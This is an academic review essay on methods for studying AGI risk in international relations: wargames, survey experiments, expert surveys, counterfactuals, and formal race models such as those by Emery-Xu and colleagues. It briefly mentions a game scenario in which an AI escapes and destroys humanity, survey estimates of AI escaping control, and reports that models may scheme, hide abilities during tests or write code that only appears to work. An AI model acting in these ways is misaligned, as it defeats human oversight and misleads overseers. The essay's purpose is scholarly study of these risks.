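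The last finding needs careful interpretation, because agreements with several parties can easily break even when most parties are honest. If each of four teams has an 80% chance of keeping its word, all four keep it in only 41% of games (0.8⁴). To know whether players were especially untrustworthy, a researcher would need both the number of broken agreements and the rate at which each team kept its word.

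A referee's more basic complaint would be that the designers built some of the findings into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, and then report that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, although they later found the faster pace more accurate. Three of the four authors designed the game, ran it and supplied the observations. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and most players came from groups already interested in AI risk.

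Gruetzemacher and his co-authors disclose all of this and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, nobody invested in safety at first, and in 2027 one team deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, told the magazine he hoped players would leave with a "more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong.

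In the Paris game, experienced players decided to race, which is weak evidence of how officials might behave. The escape and the nanotechnology came from the game's rules and its moderator, so they are not evidence of what an AI system would do. Ellison and Shepherd, in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance*, treat wargames as immersive thought experiments in which players draw on what they already know. None of the Paris players knew how a superintelligence behaves, so they could not supply that evidence either.

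Games designed for research can avoid some of these faults. A researcher can run one set of games in which inspectors can verify an agreement and another in which they cannot, then compare how often the players attack. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, favors this approach but doubts that it removes every obstacle. Players know that the destruction is not real. They may also misjudge how an adversary thinks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suspected when Europeans and Americans played China. The people who decide the results of each move often work quickly, without explaining their reasons, and sometimes steer the game in the direction they want. Open records would let other scholars check for this, and according to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution plans an open archive of wargames.

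Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors reply that wargames are better for explaining players' choices than for predicting outcomes. Tecott finds this too modest, since a researcher who understands what caused a choice should be able to say what makes it more likely. She is right about repeated games that vary one factor, but Intelligence Rising was not run that way.

Officials play such games too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 his staff held exercises in the White House Situation Room on how a race to AGI might unfold. The details are classified. If the government releases them, historians will be able to study how real decision makers reasoned about AGI before it existed.

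Researchers can also let language models play every part, which costs far less than assembling experts. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had leading models act as the heads of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. No human leader has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so it is doubtful that the models act as real leaders would. The results are more useful as a warning to governments that might ask such models for advice.

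### Survey experiments

Wargames are expensive, and each one yields a single outcome because the players influence one another. Survey experiments are cheaper. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of the scenario, so any systematic difference between the groups' answers comes from the change in the text.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used this method in *Atomic Aversion* (APSR, 2013) to test whether Americans reject nuclear weapons on principle or because they expect them to be less useful. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. One group read that the two options were equally likely to succeed, while other groups read that the conventional strike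 was less likely to succeed.

When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, only about one participant in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed, about half did. Press and his co-authors concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons depends heavily on their military usefulness and is weaker than a true taboo. No such attack had happened, but the study's claim was about attitudes, which the researchers could measure.

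Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn applied the method to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This is evidence about a small part of the loss-of-control argument, the claim that people will hand over decisions they should keep. But the study covers a modest system that gives advice, not one that resists correction.

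A researcher could use the same design to study preventive attack. Half of 2,000 participants would read that a rival country expects to have a superintelligence in six months, and the other half would read that it expects to have one in ten years. Suppose 45% of the first group and 35% of the second approve of bombing the rival's data centers. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the researcher instead ran 20 wargames per group and saw attacks at the same rates, the margin would be about 30 points, and the researcher could not tell the effect from chance.

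The experiment would give a precise answer to a narrow question. A referee would object that ordinary citizens do not order air strikes, and that nobody in the study has an opponent who might retaliate. Joshua Kertzer answered part of this objection in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), which compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public and found that scholars exaggerate the differences between them. But even presidents would be reacting to the word "superintelligence" as the researcher describes it. If the real technology arrives gradually or in an unexpected form, their answers may have little to do with how they would react to it.

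### What do national security practitioners expect?

Experts could in principle correct a researcher's bad description, because they bring their own knowledge to the question. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

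The researchers asked respondents for the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or more. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so the median does not represent a shared view. On whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical.

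Such figures are easy to misread. The web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control, which is a different claim from a median probability of 33%. The survey's foreword likewise states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so they may not think the risk is too high.

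It is also unclear what respondents meant by a loss of control. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction below 1%. Many respondents must therefore expect AI to escape control without killing millions. They may have meant something much milder than the event Rendall and colleagues describe.

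A referee would also worry about the sampling. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important issue, and 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The effect could be large. If all 111 participants answered the question about control, and only half of the 239 people who did not take part would have given a probability of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be 62% instead of 87%.

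The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, supported the survey. This is a reason to check the wording of the questions, though it does not invalidate the answers. The researchers stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident, so respondents were not reacting to that news.

Even a perfect sample would show only what practitioners believe, and nobody can yet score their forecasts about superintelligence. Forecasts about nearer events provide a partial check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on every capability benchmark that came due in 2024 or 2025. This does not mean they also underestimated the risk of loss of control, which also depends on the goals AI systems will have and on how well people can correct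 them.

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors have a good answer, because they mainly set out to measure perceptions. They cite Robert Jervis's argument that wars can result from how leaders see a situation as well as from the situation itself. The survey is most useful to IR scholars because it supplies some of the evidence about officials' beliefs that predictions of a preventive attack have lacked. Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Every respondent was based in the United States, so the corresponding evidence about beliefs in Beijing is still missing.

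### Counterfactuals with rules

The last method, counterfactual reasoning, needs no participants. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, such as that Europe would have avoided war in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand's assassin had missed. Historians use such claims whenever they call something a cause. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for separating careful counterfactuals from fanciful ones.

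They can be applied, somewhat awkwardly, to a statement about the future: "If an American company announced in 2028 that its AI was designing its own successors without human researchers, China would sabotage the company's data centers within six months."

| Criterion | What it requires | How the statement does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and what follows | The dates are clear, but the author has to separate sabotage from ordinary spying |
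| Logical consistency | The steps in between must be compatible with one another and with the change | China must believe the announcement and still think it has time to act |
| Historical consistency | Change as few known facts as possible | AI already does part of the research, so the change is moderate |
| Theoretical consistency | The steps must fit well-supported theories | It fits the commitment problem, but the threat of American retaliation points the other way |
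| Statistical consistency | The steps must fit known frequencies | States have sabotaged weapons programs, but Iran, the best-known target, had no nuclear weapons |
| Projectability | The same steps must imply something to observe elsewhere | Chinese hackers should be seeking ways to disable data centers as well as to copy models |

The third criterion works less well for the future than for the past. A historian who imagines that the assassin missed can keep the rest of 1914 as it was, but nobody knows what else will have changed by 2028, including who will govern the United States and whether Chinese companies will have caught up. The statement is a conditional forecast, and its author should acknowledge this extra uncertainty.

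Projectability helps most because it lets investigators look today for evidence about a scenario set in 2028. The statement would look weaker if they found that Chinese intrusions into AI companies only ever copied files, and stronger if they found hidden software that could shut down a cooling system. However, a state might plant such software without intending to use it.

A referee might object that a scenario can meet all six of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria and still be improbable. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but cannot make it more likely. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found in 2001 that experts who imagined alternative endings to the Cuban Missile Crisis in detail came to think those endings more probable. The criteria are therefore more useful for finding bad arguments than for showing that a good one is true.

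### How far does each kind of evidence reach?

All five methods can help with claims about people and governments. None of them involves observing an advanced AI system, so claims about whether such a system would resist correction must rest on tests of AI systems, which have the limits that Uuk and colleagues describe. Even for claims about people, the methods differ in what researchers observe and in what must be true for the result to apply to a real crisis.

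| Method | What researchers observe | What must be true for the result to hold in a real AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Nothing new, since the result follows from the assumptions | Developers face the same trade-offs as the teams in the model |
| Wargame | Choices by small groups whose opponents react | Players resemble leaders, and the rules resemble the technology |
| Survey experiment | Many individuals' reactions to a text | Leaders react in the same direction, and the text describes the real situation |
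| Expert survey | Beliefs | Respondents resemble the officials who will decide, and their beliefs do not change first |
| Counterfactual | Nothing new, but existing records can test each step | The steps still operate after the imagined change |

If a paper claims that a state would attack a rival's AI project, a well-run wargame with officials from the relevant countries probably comes closest to the real situation. A survey experiment isolates the effect of one fact much better, but its respondents face no opponent. An author could use the experiment to find out which fact matters and the wargame to see whether it still matters when an opponent can strike back.

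Combining methods helps less when they share an origin. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their race model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the designers of Intelligence Rising developed their game in workshops there. Both teams conclude that races are dangerous. Suppose a scholar gives that claim a 30% chance, and each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two independent results would raise the scholar's belief to 79%. If the game only acts out assumptions that its designers took from earlier work on AI races, the second result adds nothing, and the belief should rise only to 56%.

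## How do international relations scholars argue when they write about AGI?

IR scholars argue differently about advanced AI in refereed journals than in essays for universities and think tanks. In journals they have mostly treated AI as a tool, so they can apply existing theories and cases to it. In the essays they write about AGI directly, usually by assuming that it will exist and asking what would follow.

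### What refereed journals have published

Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024) reviews this literature and finds that it is older than one might expect. The literature centers on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, and much of it uses concepts that IR scholars developed for other subjects.

Some authors rely on formal models. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides invest more. They modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that in both, growing investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender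 missed, which has a probability of

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰

If *p* is 1%, the attack succeeds about 9% of the time. If better tools raise *p* to 50% for both sides, it succeeds 94% of the time, but at 99% the success rate falls back to 9%. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their result to AI that scales up existing capabilities. They don't need a past case of AGI because they ask what happens when people do more of something they already do.

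*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), published in *International Security*, applies economic theory to military decisions. Machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment about how to use predictions. Both may be scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies relying on AI will need people more. Brookings had published an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), as a policy paper, so the same argument can suit both a policy outlet and an academic journal. The argument applies only when AI predicts and people judge. To extend it to AGI, an author would also have to defend Lindsay's separate claim that judgment will remain human.

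Nathan Sears made a conceptual argument in *Global Policy* in 2020, drawing on securitization theory. The theory describes how people justify exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued. In national security, that is the state. Sears replaced the state with humanity and argued that governments should treat threats to human survival with the same urgency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcomed the attempt but questioned the substitution. The concept of security grew out of national sovereignty and the Cold War, and they doubt that it keeps its meaning when applied to all of humanity. They also fear that powerful states would decide what humanity's interests are. The disagreement is about what a concept means and what would happen if governments adopted it, so neither side needed a past extinction as evidence.

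Other authors choose to write about present-day AI. Erskine and Miller (2026) say they focus on existing technologies in their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, thinks the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a quieter transformation already under way.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) is the closest of these articles to the argument about loss of control. It presents a formal model of a race for a technology that may cause a disaster. The table compares it with the other articles and with two discussed earlier, on electricity and on automation bias.

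| Authors | Journal | Support for the argument | What AI is in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Journal of Strategic Studies | Formal model | A way to do more of what people already do |
| Sears | Global Policy | Conceptual argument | A technology that people might fail to control |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | International Security | Economic theory applied to war | Systems that make predictions |
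| Ding and Dafoe | European Journal of International Security | Case study of electricity | A general-purpose technology |
| Horowitz and Kahn | International Studies Quarterly | Survey experiment | A system that gives advice |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Journal of Conflict Resolution | Formal model with historical illustrations | A powerful technology that may cause a disaster |

### A refereed model of a race that could end in disaster

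Emery-Xu and colleagues list AI that is misaligned with human preferences among the risks they have in mind. They extend the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the team with the highest score always wins. In the new model, a state with score *kᵢ* (its capability minus its spending on safety) beats a rival with score *kⱼ* with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) ÷ [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the leader wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot, so a state gains little by cutting corners and tends to stay careful.

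This changes one of the earlier model's most surprising results, that rivals can become more reckless when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and his co-authors show that this knowledge leads states to relax if they are far apart, but to abandon safety to win if they are close. In one of their examples, open information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Anyone who cites the earlier result against transparency between AI developers would therefore need evidence on how decisive small leads in AI are.

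They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, their formula puts each state's safety at 55% of what it would be if only the winner's mattered. (This assumes that neither state was already taking every precaution.)

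To show that the model describes real states, they offer four historical examples:

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Secret capabilities | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The examples fit the predictions, but each cell has only one case, so a reader cannot separate the effect of secrecy from everything else that differed. The examples also don't measure the risk in the model, which is the chance that an unsafe technology harms everyone. The risk is instead a large arms buildup in the missile race and a hurried satellite program in the space race.

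The longer Manhattan Project example has a similar weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that American scientists became less cautious by 1942 because they were more certain that a bomb would work, which made the race more decisive. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity had also risen, and in the model enmity reduces safety too.

Some historical details are also wrong. The version published online in 2023 dates an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to 1982 instead of 1979, and calls South Africa's bombs thermonuclear, although they were simpler fission weapons. These mistakes don't affect the mathematics, which may be why they weren't corrected in review.

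The article by Emery-Xu and his co-authors shows that a refereed journal in the field will publish an argument about a disaster with no precedent if a model supports it. But loss of control appears in the model only as a probability, which states can lower by spending more on safety. They assume that such a disaster is possible and study how states would behave, so a referee could judge the article without deciding whether AI systems will escape control.

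### Where authors put the "if"

Many authors outside the journals handle the missing case with a conditional argument: if AGI arrives, then certain consequences will follow. Mearsheimer's article on a hypothetical Soviet invasion took the same form. The technique lets scholars of war leave technical forecasts to others. But authors place the "if" at different points in a longer chain:

AI keeps improving → AGI or superintelligence → a large shift in power → pressure to attack first

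In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal starts with the technology. He writes that if more computing power and data keep producing better models, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash start with the balance of power. They suppose that AGI will radically alter it and ask whether this would tempt states to go to war. Alex Weisiger, whose essay is examined below, assumes only that AGI exists and doubts that the shift in power would be large. A reader who combines steps from these arguments has to check that AGI means the same thing in each.

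How a scholar defines AGI can affect the conclusion more than the reasoning that follows. Suppose a scholar thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has an 80% chance of only matching people at most jobs and a 20% chance of also improving itself rapidly. Suppose the chance of a decisive military advantage is 2% in the first case and 30% in the second. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 7.6%. An author who assumes the first case, without saying so, will report 2%, and one who assumes the second will report 30%, even if they agree on every fact.

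Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) argues from a hypothetical scenario in which China announces AGI in 2027 after stealing and reverse-engineering American work, and the US government seizes control of OpenAI. A story like this can help readers notice a problem they had overlooked, such as who would own AGI in an emergency, but it is not evidence that the events are likely.

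### The essays for Perry World House and RAND

In 2025 Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published seven essays on AGI by specialists in international security. Five appeared in September in a volume produced with RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). Its editors set no common definition of AGI and printed the papers largely "as submitted". The other two, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025) and *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher 2025), followed in November. None of the seven was reviewed by a journal, so they show how scholars choose to argue rather than what referees accept.

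| Author | What AGI means in the essay | Expected arrival | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans on its own in many fields | In 15 to 30 years | The security dilemma and Cold War crises |
| Brundage | AI that does almost all computer work better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 | Technical trends and the conduct of AI companies |
| Fearon | Anything from current language models to superintelligence | Not critical to the argument | Nuclear deterrence and the limits of computation |
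| Mueller | AI that beats people at many complex tasks and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s | The record of deterrence and preventive attack |
| Vaynman and Volpe | AI that matches or surpasses people in most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s | A comparison of weapon technologies over 150 years |
| Weisiger | AI that makes better and faster decisions than people | No estimate | Wars since 1940 |
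| Dumbacher | An information technology | No estimate | International controls on nine other technologies |

Fearon is the most explicit about the danger of assuming too much. He calls it "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If an author may give AGI any ability that physics allows, it can defeat every defense, and it becomes impossible to discuss policy. So he asks what even a superintelligence could not do. If a general privately tosses a coin to decide which way to attack, it could not predict the direction, at least until the order goes out. A surprise attack on all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would require thousands of steps to go right, and no one could rehearse it. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 37%.

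This part of the argument does not depend on a past case of AGI, and Fearon supports it with evidence from the nuclear age. North Korea has less than a tenth of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He infers that a state made rich by AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The argument is strong for states, but it may not extend to an AI system pursuing its own aims. Retaliation deters a government because it wants to keep its cities, and such a system might have nothing a missile could threaten. Fearon says he has no considered view on artificial entities that act for themselves.

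Kreps draws on the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that uncertainty is the main danger, and that a fast, fairly open advance to AGI might be safer than a slow, opaque one. The history supports her claim that uncertainty can be dangerous, but it cannot show that AGI would reduce uncertainty by simulating crises and warning leaders of the consequences. She also assumes that rivals will be able to follow each other's progress, which is much of what she needs to show. Even if they can, the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggests that rivals may take more risks when they can see that the race is close.

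Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion about speed using evidence from the present. The three leading AI companies say in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies that once held back a finished model for months now describe outside testing that lasts days or weeks. He accepts that better-organized testing explains some of this change. His evidence covers companies, not governments, but other researchers can update it with every new model.

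Mueller asks what would stop a state from attacking a rival's AI project. He sorts the options into three strategies from deterrence theory: making an attack likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive. States have taken or considered nearly every form of attack against nuclear programs, so he can compare real cases. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual abilities, a claim that researchers can study before AGI exists. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility of AI taking control of weapons and starting wars itself, calling it unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

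Vaynman and Volpe have the broadest evidence. In earlier peer-reviewed research, they compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years to see when states can agree to limit them. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy, because inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They place AI in this "dead zone". But they also show that governments can influence how easy it is to tell military and civilian uses apart. In the 1960s, military missiles and civilian space rockets were at first deployed in the same way, but then the superpowers put the missiles in hardened underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognizable, perhaps with digital watermarks or separate hardware.

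They also say the plan could fail if the first state with AGI gained a massive advantage, if blurring the line between military and civilian technology brought large or lasting gains, or if the rules exposed company secrets. A referee can therefore see which assumptions to question, which is harder in an essay that only lists similarities between AI and older weapons.

Dumbacher makes a simpler comparison between kinetic technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear fission, and non-kinetic ones, such as the internet. States have signed binding treaties on several kinetic technologies but, on her account, have only informal arrangements for non-kinetic ones. She expects controls on AGI to be weak as well because it would be an information technology.

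Dumbacher's tables contain six kinetic technologies, five of which have binding agreements, and three non-kinetic ones, which she says have none. If being kinetic had no bearing on whether a technology has a binding agreement, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 5% of the time. However, one of her non-kinetic examples is the radio spectrum, which states regulate through a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union. Counting the radio spectrum as having a binding agreement raises the figure to about 23%. Dumbacher suggests the pattern exists because leaders feel less urgency about intangible harms. If so, a visible disaster involving AI could produce stricter controls than her comparison predicts.

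### Weisiger's argument step by step

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says he cannot judge how likely AGI is in the near future. He assumes it will arrive then and argues that the first country to have it would gain real but limited military advantages. Preventive war over AGI should therefore be unlikely, to the extent that policymakers agree with him. He takes much of his evidence from past wars, but each step of his argument also requires an assumption about the new technology.

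| Step | Evidence from past wars | What must also be true of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Even the best strategy is a gamble | Germany's attack on France in 1940 | It cannot remove most of the uncertainty |
| Cyberattacks do not disable a whole country | Russia's attacks on Ukraine | It is not vastly better than Russian hackers at getting in |
| New weapons provoke countermeasures | Jamming and nets against drones in Ukraine | Opponents can still adapt in time |
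| Victory in battle does not bring political control | The American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq | The occupier still needs local people to cooperate |

Weisiger claims that outwitting a strong opponent involves risk, and Germany's 1940 campaign against France supports him. The German army deceived its opponents about where it would strike and came through the Ardennes, but Weisiger points out that the French and British could have cut it off if they had recognized the deception sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble, but the attack would still have been risky. The campaign also shows that the reward can be enormous, since France, a great power with a large modern army, fell in about six weeks. An author who expects AGI to win wars quickly could therefore cite the same campaign.

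He supports this step with game theory. An opponent who acts unpredictably can prevent even a perfect intelligence from winning every time. Suppose an attacker must choose between two roads, and the defender can guard only one, chosen by coin toss. If the attacker always gets through on the unguarded road and 10% of the time on the guarded one, 55% of attacks succeed. Choosing the road more cleverly can't raise that rate. But unpredictability does much less to limit the gains from fighting better. If AGI also improves weapons and troop coordination so that half the attacks on the guarded road succeed, the total rises to 75%.

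The evidence from Ukraine is recent and closer to the technology in question. Both sides have answered each other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and Weisiger expects the same response to weapons run by AGI. Whether he is right depends on how fast each side can adapt. If one army fields a new weapon every six months and its opponent needs three months to counter it, the first army has an advantage half the time. If AGI produced a new weapon every month and the opponent still needed three months to counter each one, the opponent would never catch up.

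Weisiger replies with the good point that weapons have to be built. Heavy firepower would destroy them quickly, so factory output would limit what even a brilliant AI commander could do. This argument becomes weaker only if AGI also speeds up production, which would take longer than improving software.

His argument about cyberattacks is more open to criticism. He writes that AGI would have no reliable way to reach a computer system that is physically disconnected from outside networks. Stuxnet did reach such a system in Iran, probably on a portable drive. One success does not prove that the method is reliable, but it does show that disconnection can fail. His evidence from Ukraine is also about human hackers, although he has agreed to assume that AGI would be much better than they are.

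The United States had overwhelming military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the government it wanted in either country. Better weapons would probably not have helped, because an occupier needs local officials, police and workers to cooperate. These cases are good evidence about any state that uses AGI to conquer a country and then has to govern it through people, but they would be less relevant if machines could do most of the governing.

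The conclusion about preventive war also depends on what leaders think AGI can do. Weisiger acknowledges that the pursuit of military AI could be destabilizing if leaders believe the bolder claims, and Mueller makes the same point. Wars might start because of those beliefs even if Weisiger is right about the battlefield. Most of the American practitioners in the 2026 survey already expect AI to make escalation with China more likely.

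His assumptions are no bolder than those of his opponents, who must assume a weapon that nobody has seen. But he assumes throughout that a government commands the AGI, as governments commanded the armies in his cases, and he does not discuss an AGI that disobeys.

### CNAS and "informed speculation"

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a similar approach but describes it more bluntly. The report makes no judgment about whether AGI will emerge. It stipulates a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, then offers "informed speculation" based on the history of US-China competition and of international relations.

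Like Weisiger, the CNAS report expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. Weisiger uses the assumption to defend one conclusion, whereas the report uses it to set out five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power and four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it. This approach is hard to refute because the report does not have to predict which path the world will take. It can still be useful to officials, who have to prepare for several possibilities at once.

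The report also contains claims about the present that other researchers can check. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Chinese budgets, speeches and company plans could confirm or contradict this. This finding matters for the conditional arguments because a preventive attack is more likely if China's leaders think they are losing a race for AGI.

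CNAS includes large-scale misalignment or loss of control among its five mechanisms, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. Most of the Perry World House essays give misalignment and loss of control less prominence. Dumbacher mentions them only briefly, warning that advanced models might scheme or hide their abilities during military tests. Brundage goes further, arguing that developers do not yet know how to understand or control their systems reliably. He cites evidence from the systems themselves, such as some models producing code that looks like a solution but doesn't solve the problem.

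## Should reviewers apply a different standard to technologies without precedent?

Scholars disagree about what a referee should require of a manuscript on loss of control. Some would demand the usual evidence. Others would accept a well-built theory, or a theory with predictions researchers can check later. Still others argue that less evidence should be enough when the possible harm is very serious.

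### Keep the standard

Referees cannot check a forecast about superintelligence against what happened. If they also stopped asking for evidence, they would have little reason to publish one forecast instead of another. Suppose editors receive 100 papers, each predicting a different upheaval, and 5 are right. If the editors choose at random, about 5% of the papers they publish will be right. If referees instead ask for evidence that 80% of the right papers can supply but only 20% of the wrong ones can, 4 right papers and 19 wrong ones will pass, so about 17% of those that pass will be right.

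Many people also gain from alarming forecasts. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* says companies and commentators use apocalyptic warnings to win attention. Lindsay compares AGI with cyberattacks, because he thinks warnings about cyberattacks exaggerated the danger of catastrophic war relative to everyday espionage. He adds that AI companies call for safety rules that would make it harder for newcomers to compete. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions".

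These are good reasons to ask for evidence, but not to insist on a past case. A referee who insisted on one would reject all 100 manuscripts, including the five that are right, and might have rejected Brodie's 1946 argument about deterrence.

Interests also influence both warnings and reassurances about AI. Casper and colleagues describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research. They also note that a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not list. So a referee should check both kinds of claim without presuming that either is wrong.

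### Put theory first

Mearsheimer and Walt (2013), in *Leaving Theory Behind*, argue that IR scholars already do too much hypothesis testing and not enough explaining. In what they call simplistic hypothesis testing, a researcher picks a familiar outcome such as war, gathers data on its possible causes and looks for a statistically significant relationship, with little thought about why any of those causes would produce the outcome.

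They think many of these tests are worth little because the data are poor. Estimates of civilian deaths after the 2003 invasion of Iraq range from under 100,000 to about 1.2 million, even though the war received enormous attention. Other datasets measure the wrong thing. Scholars who tested whether democratic leaders make more credible threats used data that included many crises in which nobody had made an explicit threat. When others used better data, the democracies' apparent advantage disappeared. Standard statistical methods do not work for events that have never occurred, such as nuclear war.

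Mearsheimer and Walt consider theory especially valuable in new situations, and their first example is the deterrence theory that strategists developed after 1945. They add that we need a theory to know when past findings will still hold. Yet universities reward testing, which almost any graduate student can learn to do. In a summary of the article, Mearsheimer and Walt write that a theorist, by contrast, may work for years without a significant advance.

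Dan Reiter replied to them on Duck of Minerva that researchers should respond to a flawed test by designing a better one. He argues that testing also produces theory. For example, in 1976 Melvin Small and David Singer observed, without offering a theory, that democracies fight wars but not against each other, and theorists have been trying to explain the pattern ever since. Reiter also defends imperfect papers, because each can make progress on one part of a large problem.

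His advice is hard to apply to superintelligence itself, since there are no flawed data to repair. It works much better for the earlier steps of the argument. One paper might improve how researchers measure deception in current models, and another might test whether retraining removes it. Neither would have to settle whether people will lose control.

The political scientist Steve Saideman found it ironic that Mearsheimer played down testing when several of his own predictions had failed, including one about the rise of Germany after the Cold War. The objection is serious because the end of the Cold War was the kind of new situation in which theory is supposed to help most. But Mearsheimer's prediction was at least clear enough to be proven wrong, unlike many predictions about superintelligence.

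### Would an argument about superintelligence count as a good theory?

Mearsheimer and Walt do not exempt authors from providing evidence. They list three ways to evaluate a theory: checking its logic, checking whether cause and effect vary together, and process tracing. So far, researchers can use only the first to evaluate theories about superintelligence.

They also want a theory's assumptions to be realistic. Some social scientists accept an unrealistic assumption if the predictions turn out right. Nobody can yet check predictions about superintelligence, so authors have more reason to defend their assumptions.

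They distinguish a well-developed theory from a folk theory such as the domino theory of the Cold War, which held that if one country became communist, its neighbors would follow. The table applies their criteria to Rendall and colleagues' four-premise argument.

| Criterion | Does the argument meet it? |
|---|---|
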